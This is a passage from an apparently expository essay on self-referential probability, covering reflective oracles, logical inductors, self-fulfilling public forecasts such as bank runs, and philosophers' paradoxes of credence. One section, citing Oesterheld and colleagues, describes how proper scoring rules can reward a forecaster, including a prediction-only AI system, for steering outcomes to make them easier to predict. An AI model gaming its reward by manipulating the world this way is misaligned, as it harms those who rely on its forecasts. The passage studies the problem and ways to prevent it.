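With K + C = 100, y = 0.01 and a total weight of one million, this is less than 0.017. As the weight grows, the first term goes to zero and the bound approaches 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller y. Replacing the bettor with one who sells instead of buying gives the bound for errors in the other direction.

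If the test gives weight only to forecasts between a and b, the difference between the weighted share of 1s and the weighted average forecast converges to 0, so the share can't converge to a value outside that range.

Oakes proved that no single coherent probability distribution passes every sharp test on every sequence. The reflective predictor is such a distribution, but Kusum's tests are all continuous, so Oakes's result does not rule out its passing them.

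### Two contrary sources

The next two calculations apply the definitions and theorems from the papers above to two versions of the contrary source, which differ in how the source gets the forecast. The calculations don't appear in those papers.

#### A source that reads the exact forecast

The next bit is 1 exactly when ξ's forecast for a 1 is below one half. Consider a test whose weight is 1 for forecasts up to 0.49 and falls steadily to 0 at 0.50. On every day with positive weight, the forecast is below one half, so the bit is 1 and the error is more than 0.5. If the forecast were 0.49 or less on infinitely many days, the total weight would grow without limit while the average error stayed above 0.5, which Kusum's theorem rules out. A mirror-image test rules out infinitely many forecasts of 0.51 or more. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 0.01, so the forecasts tend to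 one half.

The share of 1s must also tend to one half, because the forecasts are unbiased in the long run when every day is weighted equally.

The betting proof also gives a limit on how long this takes. A bettor with y = 1/2 who follows this test multiplies its money by more than 1.25 on every day with a forecast of 0.49 or less, and it never loses money on other days. If K + C is 100, the forecast can be 0.49 or less on at most 310 days.

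The predictor never learns how the source chooses its bits. It gives each bit the source outputs a probability of at most one half, so the source can't be among its hypotheses, by the argument used for M. A program that consults the oracle can't read forecasts as exactly as this source does.

#### A source that asks the oracle

Now suppose the source queries the oracle on whether ξ's probability of a 1 is above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below". When the forecast is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, so the bit may be random too. This source is a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of the hypotheses.

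Treat the predictor as an exact mixture. Suppose that after the bits so far its weight on this source is 0.6, and that the other hypotheses give a 1 an average chance of 0.3. If the source outputs 1 with chance s, the forecast is

0.6 × s + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6s + 0.12.

If s were 1, the forecast would be 0.72, and the source would output 0. If s were 0, the forecast would be 0.12, and the source would output 1. The only consistent forecast is exactly 0.5, which requires s = 0.38/0.6, or about 0.63. The source is more likely than not to output 1 because this offsets the other hypotheses' effect on the forecast.

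With a weight of only 0.2, the source can't move the forecast far enough.

| Weight on the source | Forecast if s = 0 | Forecast if s = 1 | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.72 | forecast 0.5, s ≈ 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | forecast 0.44, s = 1 |

In the second case the forecast is below one half whatever the source does, so the source is certain to output 1 and the forecast of 0.44 is wrong. The bit had probability 1 under the source and 0.44 under the mixture, so after the update the source's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. If the other hypotheses still average 0.3, a balance now exists, with a forecast of 0.5 and s = 0.74.

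With probability 1, the forecast is eventually exactly one half every day, and s tends to one half as well. This is because the forecasts converge to the source's true chances, while any forecast other than one half differs from the true chance by more than one half. Solomonoff's bound on the squared errors, which needs only dominance, implies that the expected number of days with such a forecast is at most 139 if the source's starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

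So the predictor is eventually right about this source. For the source that reads exact forecasts, its forecasts are off by about one half every day, and only the continuous tests do not detect the error.

### Compared with logical inductors

A logical inductor's bias is guaranteed to converge to zero only on days that are far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next price. Kusum's setting meets that condition because the predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next one. Both proofs use a bettor that reinvests its winnings. Kusum's version also has an explicit bound for a given test, although nobody knows the constant C in it.

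However, no program can run this predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor note that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, as logical inductors are, when they forecast one another.

Calibration alone would not justify using the reflective predictor, because the deterministic methods of Kakade and Foster and of Vovk's group are calibrated in much the same sense on every sequence of bits, and they run on ordinary computers. Those methods are designed to pass calibration tests, while the reflective predictor passes them as a side effect of learning. Its forecasts also converge to the true chances of any source in its class, and it learns rules that cover only some of the bits.

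### What remains open

Every hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Kusum asks whether, conversely, every hypothesis in the class can be computed from those forecasts. Dominance doesn't guarantee this. For any distribution that gives every string positive probability, Kusum builds another that is always within a factor of two of it but can't be computed from it.

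Kusum does construct a second predictor for which the reverse holds. It stores the hypotheses' forecasts after strings made of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. To store a probability p, it sets its own forecast after one of these strings to 1/3 + p/3. A stored value of 0.8 becomes a forecast of 0.6, and 3 × 0.6 − 1 recovers it. This does little harm because an infinite sequence passes through at most one of these strings, so the storage changes at most one forecast along it, and no string's probability falls below a third of what ξ gives it.

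It is unknown whether ξ has this property without such an addition, or whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it. Kusum's result on rules that hold only with some probability applies to the reflective predictor, so it also doesn't answer the original question of Lattimore and colleagues, which was about the ordinary predictor.

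## Sentences and public forecasts that come true if they are believed

So far, it has been hard to find any forecast that remains correct once it is made. An above-p sentence, which is true exactly when its own probability is above p, has several such forecasts, including 0 and 1.

Jiang (2025), in *Truth and Dependence*, uses fixed points to classify sentences about truth. A truth value is a fixed point for a sentence if assuming that the sentence has that value leads back to the same value. The liar has no fixed point and the truth-teller has two. Jiang counts both cases as defects because a rule for assigning truth values must pick out exactly one, and these don't, just as "x is the number whose square is 4" fails to determine x.

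If we allow probabilities between 0 and 1 and fill in the jump at the threshold p, both kinds of sentence gain a fixed point at p. A below-p sentence then has only that fixed point, and an above-p sentence has three: 0, p and 1.

### Above-p sentences in a logical inductor

For each day n, let τₙ be a sentence for which the theory proves

τₙ ↔ (Pₙ(τₙ) > p),

and take p = 0.5. The argument with a buyer and a seller that worked for below-p sentences also shows which prices are possible here.

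Suppose the price of τₙ is 70 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is true on all of those days, so a trader who keeps buying earns 30 cents a share indefinitely, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The trader would also profit at 90 or 99 cents, though more slowly. So on days when the price is well above 50 cents, the price must approach $1. On days when it is well below 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the same argument applied to a seller shows that the price must approach $0. Late in the sequence, every price is therefore close to $0, 50 cents or $1.

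The middle value is the least stable. As with below-p sentences, the price can't be exactly at the threshold every day. If the price stays close to 50 cents, it must be slightly above it on some days and not on others, in a pattern that efficient traders can't exploit. Trading pushes the price of a below-p sentence back towards the threshold. But an above-p sentence is true when its price is slightly above 50 cents, so traders buy it and push the price further away.

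The logical induction criterion doesn't determine which of these values the price takes, so different logical inductors can price the same kind of sentence differently. Suppose the combined order of all the traders is to sell one share at 49 cents or less and buy one at 51 cents or more, changing steadily in between. At 50 cents nothing is traded. At $1 the traders buy and at $0 they sell, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm accepts any price at which the traders can't gain more than a tiny amount, so it uses whichever of these three prices it tries first. The result also depends on the weights it gives the traders, which determine their combined order. The argument above even allows prices near $1 on even-numbered days and near $0 on odd-numbered ones.

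A more extreme case is a quantity that equals whatever estimate the inductor gives it that day. If the estimate is 0.37, the quantity is 0.37, and no trader can profit from it. Every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

### A program that returns the oracle's answer about itself

The corresponding program M for a reflective oracle returns O(M, 0.5). It queries the oracle on whether M's probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is "above" and 0 if it is "below". M's probability of outputting 1 therefore equals the oracle's probability of answering "above".

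| Oracle answers "above" | M outputs 1 | Answer the conditions require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | always "below" | yes |
| 30% of the time | 30% of the time | always "below" | no |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | either | yes |
| 70% of the time | 70% of the time | always "above" | no |
| always | always | always "above" | yes |

The program's chance of outputting 1 can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a reflective oracle exists for each. This follows from a stronger form of the existence theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if you fix the oracle's odds for some queries in advance, suitable odds exist for all the others. If you fix the oracle to always answer "above" to this query and take the remaining odds from the theorem, the program always outputs 1, so the answer you fixed is also correct. The same method works if the oracle never answers "above" or does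 so half the time.

The reflective predictor can also have more than one consistent forecast. Suppose a source queries whether the predictor's probability of a 1 is above one half, and outputs 1 if the answer is "above". As with the contrary source, suppose its weight is 0.6 and the other hypotheses give a 1 an average chance of 0.3. The forecast is then 0.6s + 0.12, where s is the source's chance of outputting 1, and forecasts of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.72 are all consistent. If the source's weight is only 0.2, the forecast can't exceed 0.44, so the source must output 0. Each 0 then raises its weight, and if the other hypotheses still average 0.3, forecasts below, at and above one half are all possible by the third day.

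Calibration, like reflection, is compatible with every fixed point. Sentences priced near $1 are true, sentences priced near $0 are false, and if the prices stay near 50 cents, the share of true sentences keeps returning to one half. Which fixed point the prices reach hardly matters for an arithmetical sentence of no practical interest, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that a bank will fail.

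### Can a public forecast be correct?

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question of public forecasts back to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in two 1954 papers using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Simon wrote about the effect of polls on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about the price of a commodity.

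*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises Grunberg and Modigliani's argument with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published prediction and p is what happens after people react to it. If R is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed bounds, there is a prediction P* that comes true when published, so that R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is the ordinary one of working out what would happen if the prediction stayed private.

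For example, suppose wheat growers plant more when they expect a high price, and the market price is 9 − P/2 dollars if they expect P dollars. If they fully believe the forecast, a forecast of $6 is correct. If they instead expect the average of the forecast and their own guess of $4, a forecast of F dollars leads to a price of 8 − F/4 dollars, and the correct forecast is $6.40. If the forecaster announces $6.40 and the growers believe it fully, the price will be $5.80.

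Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how much people will believe the forecast, so there might be a correct forecast that no one can find.

Others doubted that the theorem applied at all. Critics objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Votes do come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate this matters little if voters react at different points, since each vote changes the result only slightly. A threshold that many people share is a more serious problem. Perdomo's example is school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another critique of Simon, argues that the real burden of the proof is sociological rather than mathematical. That seems right, since the theorem assumes that people react continuously and does not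 show that they do. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo's method works without knowing R, even if R has jumps. It starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated on any sequence, such as the one by Vovk and colleagues. The forecaster runs this algorithm for n rounds, publishing each forecast and recording the outcome, which produces n slightly different forecasting rules. For each later case, the forecaster picks one of these rules at random and publishes its forecast. With high probability, the remaining bias is at most about a constant divided by √n, for any fixed finite set of continuous tests. This is a much stronger result than those of 1954, which established only that a correct forecast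 exists.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail, and depositors read it. If the forecast is 0.3 or less, few people withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 0.1. If it is 0.7 or more, there is a run on the bank and the chance is 0.9. In between, the chance rises steadily:

f(c) = 2c − 0.5 for forecasts c from 0.3 to 0.7.

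Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would each be correct. If the newspaper covers a hundred such banks, about ten will fail if it gives each a 0.1 chance of failing, and about ninety will fail if it gives each a 0.9 chance. The newspaper is well calibrated either way, even though about eighty more banks fail with the higher forecast.

As with above-p sentences, the middle forecast is unstable. Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.48, works out that the chance of failure is now 0.46, publishes that instead, and so on. Its forecasts will be 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.10. If it starts at 0.52, they will be 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and 0.90.

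Palacio-Vera explains the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The forecaster may be unable to know what depositors would have expected without the forecast, but a public forecast that they all believe determines what they expect, so the main obstacle is getting them to believe it.

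### Why rewarding accuracy can produce a false forecast

Paying forecasters for accuracy may not lead them to any of the fixed points. A scoring rule sets the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if honesty maximises the expected payment when the forecast can't affect the event, and strictly proper if only honesty does. One strictly proper rule penalises the squared error, which is (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it doesn't, where c is the forecast.

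Now suppose the chance of the event is 0.35 + c/2. The only fixed point is 0.70. The expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

(c − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Wrongness | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.25 |
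| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.006 | 0.174 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.15 |

The calibrated forecast of 0.70 has an expected error of 0.21. Announcing 1.00 lowers the expected error to 0.15, even though the event then happens only 85% of the time. The miscalibration adds a little error, but the announcement removes more by making the event easier to predict. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that this could explain human overconfidence, if confidence makes people more likely to succeed.

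The distortion can be even larger. If the chance of the event is 0.255 + c/2, the fixed point is 0.51, but the forecast with the lowest expected error is again 1.00. With that forecast, the event happens 75.5% of the time.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in Chan's model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem more generally, partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions. It proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only fixed point isn't the forecast with the best expected score. If the world's reaction to the forecast is smooth and drawn at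 random from a broad enough range, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

#### Rules that bring the forecast back

When there are only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the chance responds to the forecast. They use scoring rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. For instance, a rule of this type could pay

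- e^(50c) × (51 − 50c) if the event happens,
- e^(50c) × (1 − 50c) if it doesn't.

This rule is strictly proper. If the chance is 0.35 + c/2, the forecast with the highest expected payment is 0.72, which makes the true chance 0.71.

The disadvantage of this rule is that it penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has this kind of problem, and point out that it would be unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When they simulated 948 random linear reactions with five outcomes and an ordinary squared-error rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

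Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the incentive by penalising only the wrongness and ignoring the unpredictability. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast, because one outcome reveals too little about the true chance. For n outcomes, the penalty is

(share that happened − forecast)² − share × (1 − share)/(n − 1),

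where the second term corrects for luck in the observed share. In the example above, the penalty averages 0 for a forecast of 0.70 and 0.0225 for a forecast of 1.00, so the forecaster does best by announcing 0.70.

This works for any number of outcomes, but the penalty averages 0 at every fixed point, so a forecaster rewarded this way has no reason to prefer one of the bank's three correct forecasts over another.

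### Should the forecaster choose among the fixed points?

An ordinary accuracy reward distinguishes between the bank's fixed points, but not usefully. The expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the forecaster is indifferent between a safe bank and a run. If a run made the bank fail 95% of the time instead of 90%, the expected squared error of forecasting 0.95 would be 0.0475, and the forecaster would prefer the run. The exponential rule above also favours the run, because its expected reward is greatest at the highest fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their two-outcome rules always favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, and that this may be undesirable even though the forecasts are honest.

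Perdomo argues that a good predictor should influence outcomes for the better. People predict disease in order to prevent it, and a forecast that merely matches the outcomes may miss the chance to improve them. Matching the outcomes can even be the least accurate option. Suppose the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so that no single forecast is a fixed point. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number slightly above it can come as close as you like to passing every continuous test, but has an expected squared error of about 1/4, the worst possible here. Always announcing 0%, or always announcing 100%, would give an expected squared error of 0.01.

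This example shows that calibration isn't enough, but not that the forecaster should choose which outcome to bring about. The error is the same at 0% and at 100%, so we can't use accuracy to judge which is better for the people concerned. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes the field's goal as finding models that do well on the data they bring about, which leaves open what counts as doing well.

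Oesterheld and colleagues are more wary of steering, especially by a highly capable AI system. They write that such a system ideally wouldn't think about how to influence the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also suggest training methods that lead to a fixed point without aiming for a particular one. In each step, the forecaster treats the true probabilities as independent of the forecast and adjusts the forecast to match them. The fixed point it reaches depends on incidental facts, such as its first forecast. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an earlier post on this idea, argues for fixed points on the grounds that, other things being equal, decisions turn out better when they rest on accurate reports.

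A forecaster of this kind has no motive to cause a bank run, but it may still cause one. The newspaper that kept correcting its forecast used this method, and the bank's chance of failure ended up at 10% if the first forecast was 0.48 and at 90% if it was 0.52. Leaving the choice to chance is safer than leaving it to a forecaster with bad aims, but someone who knows that both outcomes are possible should probably choose the better one.

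Prediction markets offer another way to limit steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small influence on the price, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. No trader can then gain much by moving the price to change the event. Such a market resembles a logical inductor, and it too leaves open which fixed point the forecast will be near.

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed avoiding the problem by asking the forecaster about a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The forecaster then can't affect the event that determines its reward. But publishing the answer may make it false. If the bank would have a 40% chance of failing without any forecast, publishing 40% lowers the chance to 30%.

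Boeken and colleagues favour conditional forecasts, which give the probability of the event for each possible reaction. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above one half, and a wave comes exactly when they don't order distancing. No single probability of a wave can be correct, but the conditional forecast "there will be a wave without distancing and none with it" is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the event.

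Even a conditional forecast can be dishonest, because nobody can check forecasts for options that weren't chosen. Suppose a hospital has two treatments, with recovery rates of 50% and 25%, and uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses the better treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 20% for the better treatment, the hospital uses the worse one and never tests the false forecast. The expected squared error falls to about 0.19, because the worse treatment's results are easier to predict.

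Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to pay the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the hospital, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The forecaster still steers the decision, but towards a goal the hospital has chosen. The bonus must be too small to make it worthwhile to steer the hospital to the worse treatment, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly how much the treatments differ. Boeken and colleagues also mention Rubi Hudson's proposal to have several forecasters compete, so that one forecaster's gain is another's loss.

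## "I am not more than half confident of this": what a rational person should believe

Philosophers who study below-p sentences usually ask what one person should rationally believe on one occasion. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice can't fake a lack of confidence. She will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half.

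"Alice will get the promotion" therefore behaves like a below-p sentence with p = 1/2. "I am not more than half confident of this" differs from it only at a credence of exactly one half, where "I am not more than half confident of this" is true and "Alice will get the promotion" is false.

### Three requirements that conflict

Let H be the sentence "I am not more than half confident of this", and let c be your credence in H. Three requirements seem reasonable:

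- Your credences obey the probability axioms. In particular, if you are certain of a claim, your credence in its negation is 0.
- You are certain of your own credences. If c is above one half, you are certain that it is, and if it isn't, you are certain that it isn't.
- You respect the known equivalence, so you give the same credence to H and to "c is not above one half".

Suppose c is above one half. Then you are certain that it is, so by the axioms your credence in "c is not above one half" is 0. By the equivalence, your credence in H is also 0, which contradicts the assumption.

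Suppose instead that c is one half or less. You are then certain that c is not above one half, so by the equivalence you are certain of H. Then c is 1, which is again a contradiction.

No value of c meets all three requirements. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, gives the same argument with a threshold of 0.9. He points out that the only probability theory it needs is that your credences in a claim and its negation add up to no more than 1. He considers it a paradox because a person can get into this position without having made any mistake, and it seems wrong that irrationality could then be unavoidable.

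One could try to avoid the problem by banning such sentences, but Campbell-Moore's earlier paper *How to express self-referential probability* argues that a language with this ban can't properly express general claims about probability, such as "Chris is unsure about something". A ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary speech. In an example from Campbell-Moore's thesis, a candidate for Prime Minister named Smith says he has little confidence in whatever the eventual winner says that day. If Smith wins, his remark was about itself, but nobody could have known that from its grammar.

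### Doubting the equivalence

Alice could escape the conflict by doubting that her boss works this way. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable judgement, which doesn't track the truth very well, from anti-reliable judgement, which tends to be wrong. If you learn that your judgement is unreliable, you should hold your opinions less firmly. If you learn that it is anti-reliable, Egan and Elga argue, the only stable response is to suspend judgement. As Campbell-Moore reports, they conclude that rational people never believe that their considered opinions run opposite to the truth, so Alice shouldn't believe the equivalence.

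If Alice obeys the axioms and is certain of her own credence in the promotion, she can be at most 50% confident that the outcome will fit her boss's supposed rule. Suppose her credence is 0.3. Under the rule, she will then get the promotion, so her credence that the outcome will fit the rule is also 0.3. If her credence is 0.8, the outcome fits the rule only if she doesn't get the promotion, which she thinks is 20% likely. She reaches the 50% maximum when her credence in the promotion is exactly one half.

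That is a lot of doubt if ten colleagues have told her how the boss behaves. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies to Egan and Elga that real people are sometimes more rational for regarding themselves as anti-experts. Campbell-Moore makes the more decisive objection that when the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence, arithmetic proves the equivalence, so nobody who is certain of basic arithmetic can doubt it. If we need another way to handle the arithmetical sentence, we can use it for Alice too and let her believe her colleagues.

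### Breaking the probability axioms

Philosophers often defend the probability axioms by arguing that if your credences break them, some other set is more accurate however the world turns out. In 2013 Caie objected that this comparison is unfair when your credences affect what is true. He proposed judging each set of credences only by how accurate it would be if you held it.

Campbell-Moore's example uses the below-half sentence and its negation. The error is the average of the two squared distances from the truth.

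| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | The sentence is | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.260 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | false | 0.250 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | 1 | false | 0.125 |

The last row has the lowest error of all possible pairs, although its credences add up to 1.5. The lowest error possible for credences that obey the axioms is 0.25. Caie concluded that rationality can require people to break the axioms.

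Caie also examined a similar argument based on calibration. As Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, the argument starts from van Fraassen's principle that it must be possible for a rational person's credences to be calibrated. Anyone who is certain of the equivalence violates this principle whatever credence they give the sentence, just as no fixed credence was calibrated in the scanner example. Caie took this as a reason to reject the principle, because the sentence can be true without contradiction and the person need not have broken any axiom.

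#### Where the accuracy argument leads

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's way of measuring accuracy has consequences that are harder to accept. For H, the most accurate credences are one half in H and 0 in its negation. Your credence in H is then not above one half, but you are only 50% confident of that. So this method can require you to give up self-knowledge as well as the probability axioms. This is awkward for Caie, who also argued against the axioms because they conflict with self-knowledge.

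The method can also require different credences in two sentences that obviously mean the same thing. For example, the most accurate credences are one half in the below-half sentence and 0 in a copy with a trivial clause added, such as "or 0 = 1". Campbell-Moore credits this observation to Benja Fallenstein, one of the inventors of reflective oracles. The method also sometimes recommends negative credences if nothing rules them out. For a sentence that is true exactly when its credence lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2, the best credence is −1/4.

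Its advice also depends on how we measure error. For one sentence that Campbell-Moore constructs, the recommended credences are 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation under squared error, but 0.5 and 0 under absolute error.

Greaves found another difficulty in 2013. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children are indoors, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, so that q is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that no child is there, her total squared error is 1, because she is wrong about that child but can correctly be certain that the other ten will come out. She would therefore be more accurate overall if she denied what she can plainly see. Greaves concluded that no decision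 theory for beliefs seems to match our judgements about what is rational in cases like this.

Greaves's own version of the promotion case is easier. The chance of promotion is 1 − c, where c is the person's credence that they will be promoted, so a credence of one half equals the chance. There is no conflict because the chance changes continuously with the credence.

#### Fitting the world as it is

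Campbell-Moore agrees with fellow philosophers Konek and Levinstein that credences should fit the world, and that it is a mistake to value credences for making the world fit them. On this view, you should hold fixed the facts as they are given your present credences, and ask which credences would be most accurate about those facts.

Suppose Alice's credence in the promotion is now one third. She is going to get it, so the most accurate credence is currently 1. But if she raises her credence to 1, she won't get the promotion, and the most accurate credence becomes 0. If she then lowers it to 0, she will get the promotion, so the most accurate credence is 1 again, and so on forever. Each of these credences is compatible with the axioms, but none is stable.

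### Credences without a single value

To find a stable answer, Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that a credence is always a single number. Her account adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences are settled as true or false in stages, each one after the sentences it depends on. For example, "my credence that 1 + 1 = 2 is above one half" is settled soon after "1 + 1 = 2". H is never settled, because it depends on its own credence. H gets a value of 0 if we count unsettled sentences as false and 1 if we count them as true, so its credence is the whole range from 0 to 1.

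This means giving up some of the usual axioms. "H or not H" is also unsettled, so it no longer has probability 1. Campbell-Moore also rewords the requirement of self-knowledge, so that you must be certain that your credence is above one half only if this is *true* in her theory's sense. For H, neither "c is above one half" nor its negation is true in that sense, so the requirement doesn't apply.

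In another version, a person's credal state is a set of ordinary probability functions. This helps because a set can be stable even when none of its members is stable. The reasoning that moved Alice from 0 to 1 and back leaves the set {0, 1} unchanged.

Caie's dissertation also questions the assumption that c is either above one half or not. Some philosophers respond to the liar paradox by giving up part of classical logic, such as the law that every claim is either true or not true. Caie argues that anyone who does so should allow the same for claims about a person's credences, which blocks the derivation of the conflict. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for suspending judgement about a sentence of this kind.

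These proposals may suit people, whose attitudes are often vague. They are less useful to a forecaster who has to publish a number, since any number either is or isn't more than one half.

### Not being certain of one's own credence

The remaining option is to give up certainty about one's own credences. Many once argued that people who don't know their own beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even people who are grossly ignorant of their beliefs need not accept such bets. Critics say the betting arguments for van Fraassen's reflection principle also assume self-knowledge. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that this dispute depends on whether people who are unsure of their credences are known to act on them reliably.

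*A Rational Agent With Our Evidence* (2024) argues that a rational person with evidence like ours would lack evidence about some of their own credences. It concludes that such a person can break the probability axioms without being irrational, which is more radical than we need here. H only requires us to give up either the axioms or certainty about our own credences, and someone who is unsure whether their credence in H is above one half can still obey the axioms.

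A principle of self-knowledge can also be true of people who aren't certain of it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if you are certain of a claim, you are certain that you are certain of it. Suppose this principle is true of you, and consider the sentence "I am not certain of this". If you were certain of the sentence, you would be certain that you were certain of it, and therefore certain that it was false, which is impossible. So you are not certain of the sentence, and it is true. If you are certain of the principle and the other axioms, you can follow this proof and become certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction if the principle is true of you and you aren't certain of it.

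Similarly, the 2013 probability function of Christiano and his co-authors obeys its rule about its own probabilities but can't assign positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and obeys the rule in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this. The paper grew out of an attempt to build a logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and so about itself.

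### What the two constructions give up

The following comparison applies the theorems about logical inductors and reflective oracles to the three requirements. It is not taken from the philosophers or from the papers on the two constructions.

A logical inductor obeys the axioms in the limit, and it learns to assign almost the same probability to sentences that the theory proves equivalent. It lacks the small part of self-knowledge that the Introspection theorem doesn't cover. The derivation of the conflict fails because the inductor isn't certain which side of the threshold its probability is on.

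Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that these sentences are perhaps closest to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be executed on a day when he doesn't expect it. Similarly, a sentence stating that its own price is below 50 cents is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 50%.

Logical induction also treats bets differently from Campbell-Moore. She shows that a bookmaker can win money from anyone who bets according to their credences on a below-half sentence. If your credence is one half or more, the sentence is false, and the bookmaker sells you a share in it. If your credence is lower, the sentence is true, and the bookmaker buys a share from you for less than 50 cents and collects $1. She advises against betting with your credences in such cases. Logical induction lets the reasoner keep betting but restricts the bookmaker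 to continuous strategies, which rules out switching abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

With a reflective oracle, the axioms hold exactly, and Alice can know her credence exactly. Suppose her boss is a program that asks the oracle whether her chance of promotion is above one half, and promotes her if the answer is "below". Her chance is then exactly one half, and if she works this out, so is her credence. This breaks the original equivalence, under which a credence of exactly one half meant no promotion, because this boss promotes her half the time. With the oracle, the problem becomes something like Greaves's version, in which one half is the correct chance.

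### Does this solve the philosophers' problem?

An ideal reasoner with exact self-knowledge would still face the contradiction. No algorithm can meet all three requirements, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the reasoner arrives at its credences. But it isn't clear that an ideal reasoner must have exact self-knowledge. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that even a perfect agent might be uncertain of its own perfection. Being unsure of one's exact credence could be a similar case, though the contradiction alone doesn't show that exact self-knowledge is the requirement to drop.

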